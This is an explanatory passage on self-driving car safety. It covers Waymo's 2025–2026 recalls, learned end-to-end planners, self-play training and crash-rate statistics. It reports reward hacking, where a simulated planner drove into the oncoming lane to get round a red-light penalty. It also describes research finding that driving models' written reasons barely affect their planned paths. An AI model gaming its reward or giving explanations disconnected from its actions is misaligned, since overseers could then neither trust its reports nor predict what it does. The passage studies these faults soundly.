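Waymo pointed out in its report that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while a car drove past a bus. That protection matters, but it leaves little margin for error. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations.

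### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it.

Slowing down is a reasonable response to a doubtful object on a dry road, but it does not remove the danger of deep water. The software had the information it needed for a sound decision, but the planner chose a response suited to a different kind of hazard.

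Without a software fix ready, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain, which NHTSA defines as the conditions a driving system is designed for, such as places, weather and times of day. The restriction covered 3,791 cars on the day of the incident, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report. Avoiding places that may flood protects a car even if it judges water badly, but the controls depend on forecasts and maps, so a car could still drive into water from a burst pipe.

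### Closed roads with room to drive

Signs and cones close a freeway ramp, and the law requires drivers to obey them. The ramp itself is usually undamaged and flat, and often empty, so a system that looks for clear space will find plenty of it.

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. A planner that relied only on an occupancy grid could make the same error.

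Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two explanations, either or both of which could apply. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car could detect the closure and enter anyway.

The two can also combine. Suppose that moving into an empty closed lane reduces a car's risk by 30 points by taking it away from heavy traffic, and that the planner applies a 50-point penalty for entering a closed lane. If the software puts the probability of a closure at 100%, the full penalty applies and the car stays out. If it puts the probability at 50% and scales the penalty to match, the penalty is only 25 points, so the car enters. Engineers could keep the car out in this example by raising the penalty or improving the recognition of cones.

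Waymo's software update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and all the cars capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June.

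Waymo told ABC13 Houston that it had "identified an area of improvement" around freeway construction. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the company stressed that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving and notified regulators before filing the recall.

### Back into the cones

The problem returned in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On Interstate 280, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic by driving slowly across the lanes in front of it. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder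 beside them, which was physically clear.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective action, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market. This was its second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

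Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The one for closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles, and the company was still developing a remedy. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances and says they caused no collisions or injuries. It also says its cars cause far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

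That reply does not settle the department's concern, which was about the workers, vehicles and equipment inside the closures. Cars drive very few of their miles in closed lanes, so a fleet could have an excellent overall crash record and still endanger the people who work there. Freeway lane closures for repairs are also routine. The particular layout of cones or traffic may have been unusual, but the public accounts don't specify it.

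The other recall concerned police officers and emergency staff who direct traffic at intersections. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If so, the software may have treated the instruction as over once it could no longer detect the person giving it. That would resemble the mistake Uber's software made when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

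A human driver told to wait keeps waiting when a bus passes in front of the officer. To do the same, software has to store the instruction separately from the track of the person who gave it, and keep it until another instruction replaces it or there is good evidence that the officer has finished. Waymo completed an update by 6 November, before it filed the recall. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers sometimes need drivers to disregard the posted rules. The car then has to give a gesture priority over a green light or lane marking that it would normally obey.

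### Do the updates work?

Waymo took only 12 days to install the school-bus correction on more than 3,000 cars, using a software update that required no workshop visits. But the defect had also spread through an update to the whole fleet, and installing a correction quickly does not guarantee that it works.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. The agency will also look for the causes of those later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public.

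Without the total number of incidents, the fact that "most" came after the correction is weak evidence that it failed. The defect was widespread for about two months before the correction, and the query opened almost a year after it. If, for example, there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the ten months that followed, most would have come after the correction, but the rate would have fallen from 5 a month to 1.5. The rate per car would have fallen further, because the fleet was growing. Even with these favourable numbers, cars would still be passing stopped school buses more than once a month.

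Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports. That is encouraging, and may mean that later changes succeeded where the first had not. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it, and schools close for much of the summer. (Separately, NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a collision in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.)

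The freeway recalls are stronger evidence that an update can fall short. Waymo revised the software to recognise construction zones and rank them above other hazards, and installed it on every driverless car by the end of June, but the cars had at least 11 more closed-lane incidents by 9 November. The number of vehicles covered by a recall had also grown about tenfold since the first one in 2024, so a mistake that each car made at the same rate as before would happen about ten times as often across the fleet.

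Waymo's school-bus correction changed how its cars ranked waiting for a bus against making way for other vehicles. If the later incidents came from the same conflict, the correction did not work. But it may have worked as designed if the cars kept passing buses for another reason, such as a stop arm hidden behind a truck.

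## Planners learned from driving data, language and simulated reward

Waymo's engineers could correct the school-bus error by changing which rule took priority. A planner that has learned to drive from examples may contain no separate rule for school buses, so engineers have to change its training instead. They can train the planner to copy recorded drivers, build it on a model that already handles language and images, or train it in simulation to maximise a score. These planners produce the path themselves, whereas Crusher's team used human routes to learn terrain penalties and left the choice of path to a conventional planner.

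### Copying recorded drivers

An end-to-end planner turns sensor data into a driving path, and engineers train it as a whole. The simplest method is imitation. Engineers give the model the camera images from a recorded drive up to some moment, and compare the path it produces with the one the driver took over the next few seconds. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. A common choice is the mean squared distance between the two paths:

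L = (1/T) Σₜ |pₜ − dₜ|²

Here pₜ is the planned position at step t, dₜ is the driver's position and T is the number of steps. If the plan is off by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres at three steps, the loss is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.12.

The loss has no term for objects, so the model learns about a mattress only from what drivers did near things that look like mattresses. If drivers in the recordings rolled over flattened boxes, the model may do the same with a flat object that no engineer listed. It may also ignore unusual objects, because they contribute little to the loss. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Waymo planner that learned from 24 million driving scenes, with one frame taken from each. If one frame in 100,000 showed a strange object in the lane, there would be only 240 such frames, and getting them all wrong would barely change the average loss.

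Squared distance causes another problem when drivers disagree. Suppose half of them pass a sofa 2 metres to the left and half 2 metres to the right. A model that always picks one side has an average squared error of 8, while a model that aims straight at the sofa averages 4.

Newer planners avoid this by learning a range of likely paths and sampling from it, but the software still has to choose one. In some tests, Hwang and colleagues sampled up to 24 paths and kept the one with the smallest average distance to the others. This method would choose a path straight into the sofa if 11 other paths ran 2 metres to its left and 11 ran 2 metres to its right. The straight path's distances to the others would total 44 metres, against 46 for any other path. The example is contrived, but it shows that a planner that chooses by agreement among sampled paths still needs a collision check.

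DeepDriving, a 2015 system from Princeton University, used a neural network to estimate 13 "affordance indicators" from a camera image, such as the car's angle to the road and its distance from lane markings and cars ahead. A hand-written controller then used these numbers to steer. The list of indicators was fixed and had none for an object such as a sofa. End-to-end planners are not limited to such a list, but without one it is harder for an engineer to find out what the model has detected about the sofa.

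### How small errors grow

A model that copies drivers accurately on recorded images can still drive badly, because its mistakes change the images it receives next. Suppose a small steering error takes the car 20 centimetres towards the kerb. People seldom drive there, so the training data contains few images from that position, and the model is more likely to make another mistake. That can take the car to a position even rarer in the data.

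A standard result in imitation learning limits how bad this can get. If the model makes a mistake with probability ε per step in situations that human drivers reach, the expected number of extra mistakes over T steps is at most εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 0.001 × 100² = 10, compared with an expected 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes. The limit grows with T² because the car has up to T chances to make a first mistake, which can then cause mistakes in up to T steps. Doubling the length of the drive therefore quadruples the worst case. A car that steers back to the middle of its lane after each error will have an expected number close to 0.1.

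A strange object can start this process. If the model brakes later than a person would, the car ends up closer to the object than any driver in the recordings did, and the model then has to plan from a position it has no examples of.

Engineers can reduce the drift by letting the model drive, recording what an expert would do in the situations it reaches, and adding those actions to the training data. Roboticists call this DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a version of it in simulation to train a camera-based planner, then adapts the planner to real images.

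Many published scores do not measure drift, because the model never drives and its planned path is only compared with a recorded one. On Waymo's own test, the path planned by the best version of EMMA was 0.54 metres from the driver's position after five seconds, compared with 0.63 for the strongest rival. Each plan began from a position that a human driver had reached, so errors could not build up from one plan to the next.

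A planner can also do well on such scores without responding to objects. On the public nuScenes recordings, EMMA's average error over three seconds was 0.32 metres. A small model called Ego-MLP had an error of 0.35 metres, although it uses the car's own recent motion and no camera images, so it could not react to an object such as a sofa. Its error was still low because most cars keep moving much as they were.

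### Tesla's system and the federal investigations

Tesla has put an end-to-end planner into its customers' cars. The release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, describe a single neural network that was trained on millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. A person in the driver's seat must still supervise.

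On 9 October 2025, NHTSA announced an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with this software, after reports that they had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), the agency was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall. A year earlier, the agency opened a similar inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas after four collisions in poor visibility.

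More inquiries followed in 2026. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports on one into a crash that killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using an automated driving assistance system.

On 3 September, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards. In October, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The petition cites three videos and no crashes, and the agency has not decided whether to grant it.

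Public records contain little about what the planner did in fatal crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports a fatal collision in which Tesla's data shows that driver assistance was on, but the details are redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe the same difficulty with three other crashes. That the system was on does not prove that it caused the crash. Autopilot is also an older and simpler product, so not all of these reports can count as evidence about the end-to-end planner.

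Red lights and school zones are ordinary parts of driving, so these cases are weak evidence about unfamiliar objects. They do show why a fault in a learned planner is hard to trace. A planner that copies people may speed past a school because it missed the sign, or because it recognised the sign but learned from some people who speed there. Waymo could identify in its recall report the two parts of its software that conflicted at school buses, but a single network has no such parts for an investigator to compare.

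### From images to a reason and a path

A language model may help with rare objects because it is trained on far more than driving data. EMMA is built on Gemini, Google's model for text and images. EMMA receives camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, then writes the car's future path as a list of coordinates.

In a fuller version, EMMA also writes a rationale that describes the scene, gives the coordinates of important objects, explains what they are doing, and names one of 12 kinds of driving decision. Waymo produced the training rationales automatically. Existing perception software picked out the important objects, Gemini described them, and another program worked out the decision from the driver's recorded path. The decision in a training rationale therefore always fits that path, but it may not be the driver's reason for taking it.

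EMMA's average error on nuScenes was 0.32 metres when it started from Gemini and 0.37 metres when it started from random values. The version that started from random values did slightly worse than the model with no camera images. Adding the rationale improved planning on Waymo's own data by 6.7%. Naming the decision produced the largest single gain, while the general description of the scene made no difference.

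Hwang and colleagues also show how EMMA handled some rare scenes. It planned to move slightly right for a garbage bag on a freeway, to change lanes for a ladder, and to slow down for a dog and for a squirrel, which it had not been trained to detect. When cones blocked its lane, it planned a path through the oncoming lane. The examples are encouraging, but the researchers chose them and give no failure rate for such scenes, and the car did not drive the planned paths.

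EMMA avoided the garbage bag, though a car might safely have driven over it. Avoiding it was reasonable if the bag could have held something hard. The images would not have shown whether it did, and EMMA cannot use lidar or radar.

General knowledge may be more useful for interpreting objects than for judging their weight. Waymo also trained EMMA to say whether the road ahead was temporarily blocked, which depends on clues such as cones and stopped vehicles. EMMA outperformed people when the researchers counted "unsure" answers as wrong. When they excluded the unsure cases, the basic version did worse than people, though extra training on road layouts improved it.

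According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), NVIDIA's Alpamayo first uses a vision-language model to write a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, then uses a second network to generate the path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises earlier training data for vague advice to be cautious, and aims for specific decisions such as slowing for a named object.

The second network learns to move random numbers step by step towards a recorded driving action. During training, engineers mix random noise ε with the recorded action a to get z = (1 − t)ε + ta, where t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to output the direction from noise to action, a − ε. Suppose the noise is −1, the recorded value is 2 and t is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.5 and the correct direction is 3. Following that direction for the remaining half gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is the recorded value.

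This network can use the vision-language model's internal data on the images, the car's motion and the written reason. It can therefore plan a path from the images with little use of the written reason. One training loss compares the written reason with a reference explanation and another compares the path with the recorded one, but neither compares the written reason with the path.

### Testing whether the reason affects the path

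In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether a driving model's written reason affects the path it plans. For Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5 and two other models, they kept the images the same, changed the written reason and measured how far the path moved. One edit turned a decision to stop for a pedestrian into a statement that the road was clear. Others deleted the reason, replaced it with full stops or substituted a decision from another scene.

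Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so the researchers also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the movement this caused. If reversing a decision moved the path by 0.5 metres and paraphrasing it moved the path by 0.3 metres, the change in meaning would account for 0.2 metres. They then compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

Changing the meaning of the planner's stated reason had little effect compared with blanking the cameras, across models and sets of recordings. Blanking the cameras is so extreme that almost any edit might look small beside it, but a planner that relied on its stated reason should still respond strongly when "stop" becomes "proceed".

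The team also ran the reverse test, erasing from the images the object that the model had named as its reason and then running the model again. An image generator filled in the background, and people checked the results for leftovers such as the glow of a tail light. The researchers prepared 425 such cases across three models. They conclude from both kinds of test that the models' stated reasoning is only weakly connected to their driving.

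Hwang and colleagues found that it made no significant difference whether EMMA wrote its rationale before or after the path. A rationale written afterwards cannot have influenced that path. Learning to write rationales may still improve how the model represents the scene, which would explain why they help.

A weak connection between the model's sentence and its plan is sometimes safer. If the model describes a mattress as a shadow but plans around it anyway, the car is safer because the plan did not follow the sentence. But a weak connection also makes the sentence unreliable for predicting the car's behaviour. An engineer who reads "slowing for debris ahead" cannot conclude that the car would slow for the next piece of debris, or that it would speed up if the debris were removed.

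*CausalDriveBench* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing. Its questions distinguish objects that affect the car's driving from those that are merely visible. This distinction is useful for unfamiliar objects, since a car must respond to a sofa in its lane but not to one on the pavement. The benchmark also measures the paths that models plan under hypothetical changes.

### Practice in simulation

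A planner can also learn through reinforcement learning, which does not require examples to copy. The planner tries actions in a simulator, is scored on the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to a high total score. In self-play, copies of the same planner also control the other road users, so they become more skilful as the planner improves.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Apple used this method. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than 10 days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. The run cost less than $8,000, based on the team's estimate of under $5 per million kilometres.

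The planner earned points for reaching its destination and lost them for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable acceleration. The team varied the weights of these rewards and penalties so that some simulated drivers were cautious and others reckless. The team also had up to 5% of the drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake without warning.

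The planner, trained without any human driving data, beat the best specialised systems on three independent simulated benchmarks. In one, which used 44,097 scenes from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions, of which the team judged five to be avoidable and the planner's fault. In Gigaflow itself, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison favours the planner because the team set every simulated driver in that test to put safety first and reduced the random disturbances.

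Cars took turns at merges, made multi-point turns to get around accidents, and changed route to avoid an obstruction 156 metres ahead, although nobody had programmed these behaviours. The same planner adjusted to the size of its vehicle. A narrow car squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn, and a larger one made a three-point turn. This is close to Gibson's idea of an affordance, because the planner learned what a gap allows each vehicle to do.

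But Gigaflow represents every fixed obstacle as a parked vehicle. It detects collisions but doesn't simulate their effects, so a cardboard box and a concrete block would be the same to the planner. The planner can learn new routes around an object, but not whether the object would give way if hit.

Later studies disagree about how much self-play contributes. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage over training a single vehicle in simulated traffic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found that variety in the training maps made a large difference. The planner caused a collision in 42.8% of tests among rule-based traffic when trained on 10 maps, compared with 3.2% when trained on 10,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to training on 100 maps cut the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, although adding three hours helped less.

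*SPACeR* (2025) warns that planners trained only for reward may behave unpredictably and coordinate badly with people. Human data may also address this problem. *SHRED* (2026) tries to make simulated traffic more realistic by giving vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards and ways of moving. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the company uses self-play to prepare autonomous trucks for rare encounters with other drivers.

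### Scores that accept crashes

The weights in a reward determine how much risk the planner should accept to complete a trip. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from published research and could calculate totals for nine of them. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes than to one that stays parked.

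For the other two, they calculated how often a car could crash before it would score better by staying parked. Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 90. If the chance of success is p, driving and parking score equally when 10p − 90(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.9. This reward therefore favours driving even if almost one trip in ten ends in a crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and the car crashes once per 829,000 kilometres, a crash would have to lose about 829,000 points for driving and parking to score equally.

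None of the nine reward functions required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. The strictest would still approve a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.)

A planner trained on a lenient reward will not necessarily crash that often, because it scores higher if it reaches the destination safely. The leniency matters most when the outcome is uncertain. If the planner meets a strange object and has a 5% chance of crashing if it drives on, then with the weights in the example, driving on earns an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 points, while stopping for good earns nothing. Driving on therefore maximizes the expected reward, even if the planner has estimated the danger perfectly.

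Knox and colleagues note that a planner crashes so often early in training that a realistic penalty for crashing could teach it never to move. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the planner improves.

Knox and colleagues also criticise rewards that score a driving habit instead of its outcome, which they found in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. One reward penalised every lane change, which may make driving calmer in normal traffic but also discourages a car from moving away from a person behaving oddly at the roadside. All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error. This can remove bad behaviour seen in testing, but its effect in untested situations remains unknown.

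### How a planner exploits a gap

Reinforcement learning searches for whatever actions earn the most points, even if they defeat the purpose of the scoring formula. Engineers call exploiting the formula in this way reward hacking. In a common example, a simulated vehicle drives in circles to keep collecting points for progress and never reaches its goal.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes planners trained by a method similar to Gigaflow's on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering a junction and penalized cars for crossing it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so a planner learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into that lane and passing the end of the line to enter the junction.

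At the highest settings of the published weights, the car loses 1 point for crossing the red line but only about 0.25 for a full second of driving against the traffic, the same amount it earns for reaching a waypoint. Going around the line therefore loses far fewer points than crossing it, and is quicker than waiting.

The team examined 110 red-light violations in a separate driving simulator. It attributed about 16% to this trick and most of the rest to the two simulators' different definitions of a violation. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. That would close this gap, but an engineer has to notice the gap first. Their planners were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on far less driving, so their results don't show that the larger planner has the same fault.

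Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had anticipated another problem with red lights. Training usually counts later rewards for less than immediate ones, which can make a long wait score worse than a violation. Suppose a reward loses 1% of its value for every 0.3 seconds of delay, reaching the destination earns 1 point and running the light carries a 0.5-point penalty. Waiting 10 seconds loses about 0.28 points, less than the penalty, but waiting a minute loses about 0.87, so the planner would score higher by running the light.

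The team limited red lights in training to 10 seconds and found that its planner also waited at much longer ones in the benchmarks. This worked because the planner had learned to wait at red lights, even though running a long enough one would still score higher under the reward formula. Further training with red lights of realistic length could undo this behaviour.

### Learned simulators and inherited errors

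Engineers can hardly collect enough real recordings of rare events, such as a sofa falling off a truck, so they want to generate them. A world model is trained on recorded driving to predict what the sensors will detect next, given the current scene and the car's action. GAIA-1, which the British company Wayve introduced in 2023, generates driving video this way. An engineer could use such a model to produce hundreds of versions of a rare event for the planner to practise on. Gigaflow gives its planner object positions instead of camera images, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest combining self-play with learned simulation of camera images.

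The main objection is that the planner also learns the simulator's mistakes. In early versions of the Tartu simulator, cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road, because the simulator did not limit tyre grip. The team added friction to correct this. It also had to vary how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration, because planners trained without this variation made no real progress in the other simulator.

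Leaving objects out of a planner's input can also cause collisions. Sisask and colleagues omitted light poles because the second simulator supplied misleading outlines for them, and the planner sometimes drove into the poles. Gigaflow's engineers found that once the planner had become very reliable, rare software bugs, such as gaps in the simulated road less than a millimetre wide, could cause most of the remaining failures.

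Errors in a learned world model may be harder to find, because no engineer wrote its physics. Its training videos contain few collisions with debris, so it has little data for predicting what happens when a wheel hits an unfamiliar box. Suppose 20% of such boxes are solid in reality but only 5% are in simulation. If the planner loses 100 points for hitting a solid box and 10 for braking, driving on loses an average of 5 points in simulation but would lose 20 in reality. The planner would learn to drive over the boxes when it should brake, and more training in the same simulator would reinforce the error.

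World models are more convincing for teaching a car to avoid objects than for teaching it what happens when it hits them. The weight of a generated sofa does not matter for avoidance, but its size, position and motion must be roughly right. Engineers can also check these against real recordings, but they would have to hit real objects to check what happens on contact.

### Avoiding new objects and using them

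There is almost no public evidence that road vehicles exploit new objects rather than avoid them. EMMA avoided or slowed down for the rare objects in its published examples, and Gigaflow's planner could not learn that an obstacle would give way. Waymo's drivability patent includes no test results, so the best evidence still comes from off-road robots, such as one from Georgia Tech that learned it could drive over saplings.

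Planners trained to imitate human drivers may already drive over some unfamiliar debris. A car might drive over a paper bag because its model recognized the bag as harmless or because the model failed to detect it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by testing the car with soft and solid objects that look different but are equally visible, and checking whether it drives over only the soft ones.

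Self-play produces actions that no engineer listed, but in the published examples the cars use free road space. Gigaflow's cars turned around in several moves to avoid an accident, and the Tartu planner used the oncoming lane to get past a red light. Both planners found these maneuvers by searching for a higher score. An engineer would have to recognise what each maneuver meant on a real road before welcoming the first and forbidding the second.

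## What testing and safety rules can show about unforeseen behaviour

Researchers noticed the Tartu planner's trick at red lights because they examined its violations one by one. A company that runs driverless cars also has to account for faults that nobody has noticed yet. It most often cites a long record of driving with few or no crashes as evidence.

### Miles without a failure

If a fleet's true rate is r fatal crashes per mile and each mile is independent of the others, its chance of driving N miles without a fatal crash is (1 − r)^N, which is close to e^(−rN) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when rN = ln 20, or about 3. A fleet with a rate above 3/N would therefore have a more than 95% chance of at least one fatal crash in N miles. When a fleet has driven N miles without one, statisticians use 3/N as a 95% upper bound on its true rate, which they call the rule of three.

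American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). A fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than average, since that is the distance N at which 3/N equals this rate. It would have to drive twice as far without a death to show that its rate is no more than half the average.

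*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, provides a closer comparison for robotaxis. Excluding freeways, human drivers in the cities where Waymo operated had 0.022 fatal-crash involvements per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had none in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. The upper bound from that record is 3/50, or 0.06 per million miles, so it could not rule out a rate almost three times that of human drivers.

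In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated that it might need 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average driver. The fleet has since grown quickly, and by June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. The upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate would still be below the human rate after one fatal crash, but slightly above it after two. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

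The rule also applies to encounters with a single kind of object. If the fleet meets an overturned horsebox once every 10 million miles, it has met about 27 of them. Even if it avoided all 27, the upper bound on its chance of hitting the next one is 3/27, or about 11%.

### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are common enough to support firmer conclusions. The table gives crash involvements per million miles from Waymo's safety data up to June 2026 and from the IIHS study, which ends in 2024.

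| Outcome | Source | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Severe enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Any known injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

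Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the same areas, using police records. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, describes an earlier version of this analysis covering 56.7 million miles.

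The IIHS researchers read every incident report and decided for themselves which crashes to count, rather than relying on Waymo's judgement. They asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the incident. They acknowledge that this is subjective, but at least two of the three had to agree on each case or settle it by discussion. They found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

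One objection is that many robotaxis crash with nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect across several companies' driverless cars. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving a driverless car injured somebody, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injuries. This makes it unlikely that empty cars account for most of the difference.

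Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating that average shows that replacing the average driver with Waymo's software would reduce crashes, but the software could still drive worse than an alert person.

The record also contains some evidence about false alarms, when a car brakes for a harmless object. If Waymo's cars did this often, other drivers should run into them from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, but there were only 13 such crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher. Needless braking may still happen, but it does not seem to cause many serious rear-end collisions.

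The crash rates cover only one robotaxi company, Waymo, because its competitors do not publish enough mileage data. Federal rules have required companies to report crashes since 2021, but not mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

### What the average leaves out

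Collisions with poles, debris and other fixed things mostly count as single-vehicle crashes. Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle crashes that caused injury, while human drivers would have had about 72. This is the strongest statistical evidence that its cars can handle obstacles, including some that no engineer listed.

But a dangerous gap in the software could easily go unnoticed in the overall crash rate. Suppose the fleet meets a certain object once every 50 million miles and always has an injury crash when it does. That would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.69 injury crashes per million miles, which is still 82% below the human rate after rounding.

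The crash totals leave out some incidents with unusual objects. The IIHS researchers excluded events such as driving over small road debris or being struck by a parking gate, because people would not call these crashes. This makes the comparison with police records fairer, but it removes many of the cases that would show how a car handles a strange object. Driving into a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash either. Waymo's cars did this on freeways in 2026, and both analyses leave out freeways.

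The averages also pool many versions of the software. Suppose a new release drives 4 million miles a week for eight weeks, or 32 million miles, without a serious-injury crash. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.09 such crashes per million miles, less than half the human rate of 0.21. This is useful evidence about serious injuries. For fatal crashes, the same bound is more than four times the human rate, and Waymo will probably replace the release before the fleet has driven far enough to lower it.

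Waymo says that recent miles make up most of its totals because its fleet has grown so fast, and that it tests each release separately before using it. Waymo has to find any faults an update introduces through those tests. Crash counts would not have revealed the problem with the update that made cars drive past stopped school buses in 2025, because Waymo linked no collisions to it.

### The chance that the next object is new

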